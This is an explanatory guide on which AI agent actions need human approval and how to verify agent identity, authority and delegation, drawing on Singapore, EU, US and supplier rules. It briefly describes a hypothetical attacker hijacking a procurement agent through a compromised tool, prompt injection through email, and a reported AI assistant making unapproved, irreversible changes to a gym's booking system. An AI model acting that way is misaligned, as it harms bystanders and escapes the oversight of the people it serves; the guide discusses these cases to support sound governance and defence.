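# Deciding which AI agent actions need a human, and verifying identity when no human is present

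## What agents do, and what is lost when no human is present

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools. The tools are ordinary software that the model can call, such as a search function, a database, an email account or a bank's payment interface. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, sort out IT requests and, in some cases, move money. These companies must decide which of an agent's actions need a person's approval and which can go ahead with nobody watching. For actions nobody watches, they also need another way to show which agent acted, for whom, and with whose permission.

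There is no agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, acknowledges this and lists common features instead: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

An agent that pays supplier invoices might receive one by email for $4,200 of packaging. It looks up the purchase order, checks the warehouse record to confirm that the goods arrived, compares the supplier's bank account with the one on file, writes an entry in the ledger and sends the bank a payment instruction. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber security agencies from five countries distinguish such an agent from a chatbot. Generative AI makes text or images for a person to use, while agentic AI connects that ability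 to other software and acts.

Companies have long used programs that follow fixed rules to pay invoices automatically. *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook the World Economic Forum produced with the consultancy Capgemini, offers a test for distinguishing agents from such programs, which is whether the company can define success without specifying every step. A program that pays invoices matching a purchase order and rejects the rest fails this test and counts as plain automation. If an invoice is missing its order number, an agent might search old emails for it, write to the supplier, or infer from the amount and date which order the invoice belongs to. No one reviewed these steps in advance because no one had written them down.

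### Action-space and autonomy

An agent's action-space is everything it can technically do with its tools and access. It depends on which systems the agent can reach (a sealed test environment, the company's own databases, outside services) and whether it can change them or only read them. An invoice agent that can only read the inbox and the ledger has a small action-space. Permission to write to the ledger enlarges it, and a connection to the bank enlarges it much more. The largest increase comes from using what IMDA calls a computer use agent, which operates a browser by clicking and typing as a person would. If a company gives such an agent the finance manager's bank login just to pay for packaging, the agent can do whatever that login allows, which may include adding new payees or raising payment limits.

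IMDA offers "authority" as another name for action-space, but it helps to distinguish them because what an agent can do often differs from what the company has decided it may do. The World Economic Forum reports that organisations understand what their agents can do but struggle to define what those agents are allowed to do. In the browser example, the agent is able to add payees but has no authority to, and only its instructions, which it may misread, prevent it from doing so.

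Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself when and how to act. An agent that must follow a written procedure line by line has little autonomy, while one told to use its own judgement has a lot.

An agent can have a lot of autonomy and a small action-space, or the reverse. IMDA illustrates this with software engineering agents. One follows its own plan to diagnose a fault and can search and read any file, but it cannot change files or reach outside systems. Another can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step or along a fixed procedure. Accounting agents can differ in the same way. One might search three years of invoices for duplicates in whatever order it chooses but only be able to write a report, so its worst mistake is a wrong report. Another might have live access to the bank but follow a nine-line procedure and stop for the clerk before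 every payment. Nearly all the safety in the second case comes from the procedure and the stop. If someone removes both to save time, the agent has wide access and wide freedom without having been given any new tools.

### Four degrees of human involvement

IMDA counts both human involvement and the agent's instructions as part of an agent's autonomy. It describes four degrees of human involvement, which the right-hand column applies to the invoice agent, with an invented limit of $5,000.

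| Degree | What the person does | The invoice agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | The clerk approves each ledger entry and each payment |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, and can pause the agent or take over at any time | The agent matches invoices alone, but every payment waits for the clerk |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or steps in after failures | Payments up to $5,000 go out; larger ones and failed matches wait |
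| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit afterwards | Every payment goes out; a reviewer reads a sample on Fridays |

The names of the degrees can mislead. In the third degree a human "approves", but nobody approves payments within the limit. If the company receives 1,000 invoices a month and 900 of them are for $5,000 or less, up to 900 payments a month leave the account in unattended operation, meaning that no person approves or observes the action as it happens. The fourth degree can mislead too, because IMDA's "observes" also covers a person who looks at the records later. Someone who reviews the records on Friday can find a bad payment from Tuesday and perhaps get the money back, but was not watching when it went out.

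Unattended operation and autonomy also differ, though IMDA's scale combines them. An agent that follows a strict procedure overnight decides very little even though nobody is present, while an agent that drafts its own plan for a clerk to correct decides a good deal with a person there. A manager who calls an agent "fully autonomous" could mean either, and the distinction matters because a tighter procedure limits the agent's decisions without making anyone present.

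Companies have a reason to move down the table, because continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, as IMDA acknowledges, and a clerk who must approve each lookup gains little from having an agent do it. Looking at what the clerk does now makes it easier to see what the company gives up as it moves down.

### The two jobs in pressing "pay"

The clerk logs in to the bank with a password and a code from a phone, opens the invoice, and notices that the supplier's account number has changed since last month. The clerk calls the supplier, confirms that the change is genuine, and presses "pay".

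With that press, the clerk completes a judgement that this payment to this account is right. The press also leaves evidence of who authorised the payment, because the bank's record ties the instruction to the clerk's login. Security specialists call this property non-repudiation, meaning the evidence is good enough that the person who authorised the act cannot credibly deny it later. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo single out financial transactions and the sharing of health information as areas that require it.

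The two jobs come together only because one person happens to do both. A clerk who presses "pay" without looking still leaves a normal record of approval, even though they never judged the payment. Fisher and Galluzzo argue that agents which ask for approval too often train people to click "allow" by reflex, and that this undermines accountability too. That seems right, although the record still shows that the clerk clicked, even if it is now poor evidence that the clerk meant to authorise that particular payment.

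Without the clerk, nobody does either job. The quickest way to get an agent working is to give it the clerk's login, which hides this gap because the bank's records then attribute the agent's payments to the clerk. If a payment is fraudulent, nobody can tell from those records whether the clerk, the agent or a thief with the password sent it. In its post, NIST warns against sharing logins this way and says each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the person or system that operates it.

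An agent with its own login can still cause the same confusion if its access is too wide. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation checks the agent's permissions only once, when it goes live. An attacker later breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because every entry carries the name of a trusted agent. No human has judged whether the payments should go through, and the misleading logs are arguably worse than no record because they delay the search for the culprit.

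Good proof of whose agent is acting does not make up for missing judgement either. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a case that ABC News had reported the day before. An AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules permitted, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. A flawless record of whose assistant it was would have helped the gym complain to the right person, but would not have prevented the removal.

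This is why decisions about autonomy and identity checks belong together. Raising the invoice agent's limit from $5,000 to $20,000 changes the approval rule, but it also removes the clerk's login as evidence for each payment that no longer waits for the clerk. The company is left with whatever it can show about the agent and about the person who set the limit. If it can show little, it has a reason to keep the clerk even for invoices that the agent handles well. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) makes the same connection from the technical side. It calls for access systems to distinguish agents from people so that they can manage everything from actions a person approves to actions an agent takes alone. The effort should fit the stakes. The agent that only reports duplicate invoices needs a name in the logs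 and strict limits on what it can read, but not the proof that a bank wants for a transfer.

### Authentication, authorisation and delegation

When the clerk was present, the company could answer several questions with one login. For an agent, it has to answer them separately, and people often use the terms for these questions loosely.

Authentication is checking that an agent or person is who it says it is. When a payment instruction reaches the bank, the bank checks that it came from the company's invoice agent, for instance by verifying a signature that only the holder of that agent's secret key could have made. This does not establish whether the payment is allowed.

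Authorisation is deciding what an authenticated agent or person may do. For example, the bank or a control system inside the company decides whether this agent may pay this supplier $4,200 today.

Delegation is when a person or organisation gives an agent limited authority to act for them. For example, a finance manager may let an agent pay invoices that match a purchase order, up to $5,000 each, until the end of the year. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than they hold themselves, so a manager who may approve $10,000 should not be able to let an agent pay $20,000. IMDA also recommends that the organisation record the delegation clearly. A signed, machine-readable record of the delegation and its limits is called a mandate.

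Any of these can fail while the others hold. If the genuine agent tries to pay an account that is not on file, authentication succeeds but authorisation should fail. If a thief copies the agent's access key, the manager's delegation is still sound and the limits are still in force, but the wrong party is acting under them. NIST's post stresses that a static key like this does not prove identity, because anyone who holds it can use it.

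Companies are most likely to miss the case that involves no attacker. An engineer, tired of payments getting stuck, raises the agent's limit in the software from $5,000 to $50,000. The agent still authenticates correctly, the system authorises its payments, and every automatic check passes, but nobody with authority over the company's money agreed to the new limit. When a clerk pressed "pay", the clerk's own approval limit would probably have exposed the change. Without a clerk, it will come to light only if a person or a program compares the setting with a record of the delegation.

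### The guidance and its standing

Organisations looking for official direction will find several documents from 2026, none of them legally binding. IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. The framework, which IMDA describes as a living document, is voluntary and sets out what organisations "should consider". On 3 July, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) jointly with banks and financial technology companies (Rajah & Tann Asia, *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*). SAFR proposes checking each decision an agent makes before it is executed. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory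 expectation, and it does not forecast future guidance or expectations. The World Economic Forum's playbook, published in May, carries a disclaimer that its findings do not necessarily represent the views of the Forum or all its members. The NIST draft by Booth and colleagues, from February, requests comments on a possible demonstration project and sets no requirements. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), an advance notice for a conference talk. The notice describes the demonstration project as planned.

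The cyber security agencies' guidance, published in May, is also advice, but it is stricter than the rest. The agencies recommend using agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that took this literally would struggle to justify an agent that pays suppliers on its own. By contrast, IMDA's third degree includes an agent that does so below a set amount, and SAFR has payments among its main uses. The agencies' advice is stricter partly because they wrote for government and critical infrastructure as well as for industry. Still, a company that cannot yet tell its agent's actions from its clerk's would do well to start from the stricter advice.

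An organisation first checks whether the law or a supplier's terms require a human. It then scores the use case, sets the level of autonomy and rejects whatever is still too risky. For the rest, it chooses which actions need approval, tests whether the approvers catch errors, and gives the agent an identity and provable authority for what runs unattended. Finally, it reviews the permissions once the agent is at work.

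## Uses for which law or supplier terms require a human

Some uses of AI agents are illegal however well the agent performs. For others, a law, a regulator or the contract with the model supplier requires a human. A low risk score doesn't change either restriction, so a company needs to check for both before it scores a use case.

Rules that require a human differ in when that person acts. Some require a person to approve an action before it takes effect, while others let anyone affected ask for a human review afterwards. The weakest require only that someone be able to step in, so an agent can act thousands of times without approval.

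Few of the rules below apply to the invoice agent because it makes no decisions about people's jobs, credit or rights, although payment law has its own requirements for proving who authorised a transfer. An agent that screens job applicants is subject to nearly every rule below.

### Practices the EU bans

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU, and to companies elsewhere whose systems produce output for use there. Article 5 bans certain practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview counts nine of them:

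- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- recognising emotions at work or in education
- sorting people by biometric data to infer protected characteristics
- real-time biometric identification by police in public places
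- generating sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

Adding a human approver does not make these uses legal. A social scoring system is still illegal if a clerk approves each score. The exceptions are narrow. For example, employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, and police may use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on verifiable facts about a crime.

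The first eight bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth took effect on 2 December 2026 under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A seller breaks the ninth ban by marketing a system made for such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A company that uses a system breaks the ban only if it intends to make such material, so an image that a marketing agent produces by accident does not count.

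Fines for breaking Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A year after the first bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them. A banned use is still illegal, even if a fine seems unlikely.

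### The high-risk list

The Act allows "high-risk" systems but imposes extra duties, including human oversight. Some are safety components of regulated products, such as surgical robots. Office agents are more likely to qualify through Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces the list, which includes systems that filter job applications, influence promotion or dismissal, judge a person's creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, or set priorities among emergency calls. The credit entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

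The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to read the list. They are a consultation draft, and even the final version will not bind courts. In one example, a system that assesses companies' creditworthiness from their balance sheets falls outside the list because the credit entry covers only natural persons. An agent that vets business suppliers this way would therefore normally fall outside it too.

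According to the Commission, keeping a person in the process does not take a system off the high-risk list, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose and a human approver does not change that purpose. Human oversight is a duty that comes with high-risk status.

There are real exemptions, which the European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out. A listed system can escape high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of the following:

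- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment

The work people do around the system can help show that its task is preparatory. But a system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance, reliability or behaviour. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must also document its reasoning and register the system.

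Under the draft, the Commission treats linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together. A company could not avoid the rules by having one agent summarise CVs, another score the summaries and a third reject the low-scoring candidates. A component falls outside the rules only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence the decision. The summarising agent would probably fail that test, since a poor summary can get a candidate rejected.

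The European Commission writes that a provider marketing a general-purpose agent for every kind of office work cannot rely on its terms of service to exclude high-risk uses if its examples and sales material promote them. A customer can also become responsible. If an agent's intended purpose excludes recruitment and the customer's personnel department starts using it to rank applicants, the customer may have changed that purpose and so taken on the provider's legal duties. These are much heavier than the duties of a deployer, the EU AI Act's term for an organisation that uses a system.

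### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 sets the oversight requirement for high-risk systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to supply the system in a way that enables the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
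- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or something similar

These are abilities, and the article requires a person to approve an action in advance only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to police, border or asylum work where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

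When an action cannot be undone, a requirement that a human be able to intervene can in practice mean that a human must approve the action first. An overseer can reverse a low exam mark the next day, but cannot take back a rejection email. If an agent sends that email as soon as it finishes scoring, an override is useful only before the email goes out. Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, though it does not state this rule.

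None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus delayed the start date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators said they did this because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities. Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so companies should not plan on another delay.

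If a provider puts an Annex III system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption may not last long for agents, since suppliers often replace the underlying model or add tools. A company that plans to rely on it should agree with its supplier on which changes would end it.

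### Decisions about people under the GDPR

A company that makes decisions about people in the EU has legal duties before 2027, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and the AI Act leaves it intact. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

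So for significant decisions the starting point is a human decision before the effect. There are three exceptions: the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The required human then comes in afterwards, and only if the person asks. (In November 2025 the Commission proposed to reword Article 22, so companies should check the wording in force.)

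The article left unclear whether it applies when a machine produces a score and a person formally decides. The EU Court of Justice ruled on one such case in December 2023, involving SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, applicants could not get an explanation from either company, because the lender would not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA, having made no decision, would not have to explain it.

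The ruling matters for any agent that scores people for someone else to act on. A supplier whose agent rates tenants for landlords cannot assume that Article 22 applies only to the landlords. If landlords almost always refuse tenants with low ratings, the law may treat the supplier as making the decision. It is less clear how much reliance counts as "strong", and companies should expect disputes about it.

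### Singapore's banks and US federal agencies

MAS, Singapore's financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and expressly include AI agents. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the requirements on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and capability apply from 7 October 2028.

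Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes the draft that MAS consulted on. The draft was non-binding, though the firm expected MAS to look at AI governance in its inspections. In it, MAS made boards and senior managers responsible for AI risk. It asked institutions to list their AI uses, rate each one partly by how much autonomy and human oversight the system has, and give overseers the skills and authority they need. The draft listed human oversight among the life cycle controls, so if the final text does too, the detailed expectations about overseers start only in 2028. As Hogan Lovells describes it, the draft set no general requirement for approval before an action or for review on request, and let each institution work out what oversight its risks call for.

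A Singapore bank that wants approval rules for individual agent actions can consult SAFR, the framework MAS published with industry in July. Fintech News Singapore reported that, before issuing the guidelines, MAS did not commit to making SAFR mandatory.

The Office of Management and Budget set rules for US federal agencies on "high-impact" AI in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety. The label applies even when a person is in charge of the decision, which matches the Commission's position on Annex III.

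The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for such systems, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring and operator training. Agencies must also provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable, and give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless it obtains a waiver. The rules therefore require that humans can intervene and can review decisions afterwards, but contain no general requirement for a human to approve each decision first. They bind agencies, and private companies mostly encounter them as suppliers.

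### What the model suppliers require

A company that builds an agent on a supplier's model also accepts the supplier's usage policy, which applies by contract even where no AI law does. Suppliers revise these policies often, so this section dates each version it describes. A company should read the version in its own agreement.

Anthropic's September 2025 policy had the most explicit requirement for a qualified reviewer. It covered high-risk areas including law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment, housing and journalism. When the model's output in these areas reached consumers, a qualified professional in the field had to review it before it went out or a decision became final, and the company deploying the model had to disclose its use of AI. The requirement did not apply to dealings between businesses.

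OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas such as employment, credit, insurance, education and essential government services. The reviewer did not need a particular qualification. But OpenAI separately prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved.

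Google's December 2024 policy prohibited making automated decisions "without human supervision" in high-risk areas if those decisions materially harm individual rights. Supervision is a looser term than review. A manager who watches a dashboard and can halt the agent arguably supervises it, even without reviewing any individual application.

Some uses are forbidden even if a human reviews them, such as producing child sexual abuse material or malware. OpenAI's prohibitions also included social scoring, inferring emotions at work and predicting crime from personal traits. These three closely follow bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, so a company with no European business could still break its contract with OpenAI by doing them.

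### A recruitment agent

IMDA describes how customers use recruitment agents sold by X0PA, a software company. People make the shortlisting and final selection decisions. The agents give recruiters matching scores and the reasons for each ranking, and recruiters can override them. Training covers the agents' known weaknesses. They may misread unusual career paths, judge candidates less reliably when there is little data, and miss things in interviews such as communication style. IMDA gives no figures for how often recruiters disagree with the agents, so its account suggests the design is sensible but doesn't show how well it works.

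Suppose an employer in the EU wants a similar agent to advertise vacancies, score applications, interview candidates by video, recommend a shortlist and book meetings. The employer first checks which uses are banned. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on Article 5 extend the workplace ban on emotion recognition to job candidates, so if the video tool rates candidates as nervous or enthusiastic from their faces and voices, the employer has to switch that feature off.

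Annex III explicitly lists recruitment, including targeted job advertisements and the filtering of applications. X0PA's checkpoints would not change this. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, notes that a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a human makes the final one. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads the draft guidelines as treating analysis and filtering as a continuum, which makes it hard to argue that the scoring is only preparatory. The exemptions do not apply in any case, because scoring people on their likely performance is profiling.

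Under the GDPR, a recruiter's approval of a shortlist may not count as human involvement in rejecting the applicants left off it. Say 400 people apply, the agent ranks them, and the recruiter reads the top 20 and approves them as the shortlist. The other 380 are rejected without anyone reading their applications, which is hard to distinguish from a solely automated rejection. Reading them at two minutes each would take nearly 13 hours. The employer could have someone do that, or it could argue that automated sifting is necessary for the hiring contract. European data protection authorities have accepted that this argument is possible for a firm with tens of thousands of applicants, but it looks weak with 400. If the argument succeeds, each rejected applicant can still ask for a person to reconsider.

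| What the agent does | Result of the screen | When a person must act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infers emotions from interview video | Banned in the EU | No approval can make it lawful |
| Targets job advertisements | High-risk duties from December 2027 | Must be able to intervene |
| Scores and rejects applicants | GDPR now; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Before the rejection, or on request if an exception applies |
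| Recommends whom to hire | GDPR now; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Before the decision |
| Books meetings with people the recruiter has chosen | Probably outside these rules | No requirement |

The supplier's terms may be stricter than the GDPR. Anthropic's 2025 list named résumé screening, so if the applicants count as consumers, a qualified person must review each rejection before it becomes final, even where the GDPR would allow review afterwards. Of the five actions, only booking meetings goes on to scoring with every level of autonomy still available.

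### Nominal oversight

Critics object that a person can satisfy such rules without exercising any judgement. For example, a recruiter who approves 200 recommendations in ten minutes spends an average of three seconds on each. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, an expert named Walter complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea". Walter argues that human reviewers do not always judge well, partly because they often cannot see how the model reached its result.

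Legislators partly anticipated this, and Article 14 mentions automation bias by name. But it requires only that the provider enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, and a recruiter who is aware of it can still approve an agent's recommendations without checking them. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by concentrating on providers, the Act does not adequately deal with design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce. Workload is one example of context, since the provider of a recruitment agent does not decide whether a recruiter must review 200 files in a morning.

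Article 26 of the Act requires deployers of high-risk systems, including employers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" might include enough time to do the job, though the Act does not specify this. The Digital Omnibus softened the separate duty to train staff about AI. Companies must now take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

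Data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22 require human involvement to be meaningful rather than a "token gesture", and require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. If a company doesn't meet these requirements, its decision counts as solely automated, even if its documented process includes a human. This is probably the strongest legal answer to nominal oversight, because a company gains nothing by having someone approve decisions without really reviewing them.

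None of these texts sets a minimum review time or a number of errors the overseer must catch. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes and how long they take, since low figures may indicate rubber-stamping. Low figures may also mean the agent is usually right and the cases are easy. To tell the difference, a company has to give reviewers some proposals it knows are wrong and see whether they notice.

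## Scoring a use case and assigning a level of autonomy

A company that has checked the law and its supplier's terms still has to decide how far each agent may act alone. It can do this in four steps:

1. List every action the agent could take with its tools and access.
2. Ask whether a fixed workflow could do the job instead.
3. Score each action for impact (how much harm an error would do) and likelihood (how probable an error is).
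4. Assign each action a level of autonomy.

### Listing what the agent can do

Suppose a retailer wants an agent to handle customer refunds and keep supplier records up to date. The list of actions should come from the agent's permissions, because a job description leaves things out. This agent can look up orders, issue refunds, send email from the company's address, and read and edit the supplier file. An engineer let it edit the file to correct phone numbers, but the same permission lets it change the bank account where the retailer sends a supplier's payments, which nobody had in mind when describing the job.

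The retailer notes how often it expects the agent to take each action, how much money the action can move each time, and whether anyone could undo it.

The score applies to a particular use of a model, not to the model itself. The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA, 2026), which represents about 150 financial firms, responded to MAS's draft guidelines on AI risk by asking it to stop using "use case", "model" and "system" interchangeably, because risk comes from how a firm uses a model. The same model can summarise meetings and edit bank details, but these tasks carry different risks and need separate scores.

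### Whether the job needs an agent

IMDA points out that fixed workflows suit some jobs better than agents do. A fixed workflow follows the same written steps every time, so it treats identical refund requests the same way, while an agent may treat them differently. A person who finds a mistake in the workflow's steps can also correct it.

The World Economic Forum's test for finding jobs that an agent could do is whether the company can define success without specifying every step. The retailer should also ask whether it could specify the steps. If it could, as with "Refund the price paid if the item came back within 30 days", the job doesn't need an agent.

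Banks ask a similar question about AI models. In its information paper *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), MAS reports that most of the banks it reviewed made developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. Some also required developers to build the simpler model and show how much better the complex one performed. The retailer could likewise run written rules over last month's refund requests and compare the results with the agent's. If the rules correctly settle nine requests in ten, only the remaining tenth is a candidate for an agent.

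Many companies will end up with agents that combine fixed rules with some autonomy, as IMDA observes most business agents already do. Bank of Singapore, the private banking arm of OCBC, uses agents to help write memos on where a customer's wealth came from. According to the case study in IMDA's framework, the agents extract figures from tax filings and company reports, draft the text and check it. They run only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they have no authority to decide whether the bank accepts the customer. People review the figures partway through and approve the final memo.

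### What makes an error costly

IMDA lists five factors that affect impact and five that affect likelihood, but it doesn't weight them or say how to combine them.

The domain determines how much error a company can tolerate. A payment error costs money immediately, while an error in an internal meeting summary usually just requires an awkward correction. IMDA also considers how many business processes depend on the agent and how critical they are. For example, a wrong entry in the supplier file affects every later payment to that supplier.

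Access to sensitive data matters even if the agent can't change anything. An agent that reads customers' addresses can leak them, so it is riskier than one that reads only published prices. The risk grows if the agent keeps a memory between sessions, because its reply to one customer could then include something another customer wrote earlier.

Access to external systems lets an agent do harm outside the company. For example, an agent that sends order data to a courier's system may share confidential information or overload that system with requests. An agent that uses only internal tools is much less likely to do either.

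The scope of an agent's actions is much the same as its action-space. For example, an agent can damage a database only if it can write to it.

Reversibility depends on what follows from an action as well as on the action itself. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can move a meeting it booked wrongly, with an agent that emails people outside the company. It warns that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers further obligations, as a sale or a contract does. Companies can easily misjudge the reversibility of a change to bank details, because restoring the old account number is easy but does not recover a payment already sent to the new one.

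### What makes an error likely

More autonomy makes an agent less predictable, so an agent that plans every step is more likely to err than one that follows a written procedure. Errors are also more likely when the task is complex. IMDA contrasts a simple task, picking action points out of a meeting transcript, with a complex one, applying a nuanced data-sharing policy to requests from outsiders. Each additional step adds another chance of error. If an agent gets each step right 99.5% of the time, its errors are independent and nothing corrects them, it will complete a ten-step task without a mistake only about 95% of the time (0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.951).

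External systems affect likelihood as well as impact, because outsiders can use them to influence the agent. An attacker would find it hard to reach an agent that reads only a knowledge base kept by trusted colleagues, but an agent that reads the web or incoming email may encounter a prompt injection, which is text written to make it follow an attacker's instructions. IMDA recommends mapping how such untrusted data could move through the system. In the retailer's case the path is short, because anyone can email the agent and the agent can change bank details.

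An agent that another company provides or runs is harder to assess. A company can inspect an agent it built, but it may have little idea how a supplier's agent handles data or when the supplier changes it.

System complexity is about how the parts fit together. IMDA contrasts one agent working through a sequence of steps with several agents handing work to each other and making decisions together. In its example of a spreading error, an agent invents an inventory figure, which causes later steps to order far too much or too little stock. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends splitting a powerful agent into several narrow ones. Splitting would keep the retailer's refund agent away from bank details, but each handover would add a place where one agent could misinterpret another's output or pass on an error.

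The method is circular because autonomy is both an input to the score and what the company is trying to decide. One way around this is for the retailer to score each action twice, first as if the agent acted alone without limits, and then with the limits and level of autonomy the retailer proposes. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a summary of the consultation, MAS proposed a similar pair of assessments in its draft, one of the inherent risk before controls and one of the residual risk after them. If the second score is much lower than the first, the company is relying heavily on its controls and should test them accordingly.

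### Impact, complexity and reliance

MAS uses three dimensions, compared with IMDA's ten factors. The dimensions come from the practice of the banks in MAS's 2024 paper, and MAS made them the minimum in its draft guidelines. Impact covers financial, operational, regulatory and reputational harm to the bank, its customers or others. Complexity covers the nature of the AI system and how new the application is. Reliance covers how much autonomy the AI has and whether people are involved to reduce the risk.

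Impact means much the same in both schemes, and MAS's reliance corresponds to IMDA's autonomy. MAS's complexity corresponds to IMDA's task and system complexity but also includes novelty, so a retailer that had never let software edit supplier records would have a reason to score that use higher under MAS's scheme, even if the task were simple. MAS has no separate dimension for exposure to outsiders, which IMDA lists, so a company whose agent reads email from strangers should add one to its scoring sheet.

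ASIFMA argued against using complexity as a main dimension because a simple model can seriously affect clients, while a complex internal tool may carry little risk. It added that if every agent counts as complex, the label doesn't distinguish between them. ASIFMA's members would benefit from lighter rules, but the last point is right. Complexity does affect how often an agent errs, as the ten-step calculation shows, so it seems best to keep it as part of likelihood. A complicated agent whose errors do almost no harm would then still get a low score.

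In its final guidelines, MAS asks institutions to consider factors such as the consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy they have given the AI, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). Basic policies are enough when poor performance is unlikely to cause material harm, as when AI proofreads emails. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on further guidance for agents, so a bank that designs its scoring now should expect to revise it.

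### Calculating expected loss

Where errors cost money, a company can calculate the expected loss from a type of action by multiplying the number of actions by the error rate and the cost per error. Comparing these losses shows how much more one type of action matters than another, which labels such as "high" and "medium" do not.

Suppose refund requests turn out to be too varied for written rules, so the retailer has its agent handle the whole job. The agent issues 10,000 refunds a month, averaging $40. It also changes the bank details of 50 suppliers a month, each owed $200,000. It gets 0.5% of each task wrong, and the retailer recovers none of the money.

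| Action | Number a month | Expected errors a month | Cost of an error | Expected loss a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund | 10,000 | 50 | $40 | $2,000 |
| Change of bank details | 50 | 0.25 | $200,000 | $50,000 |

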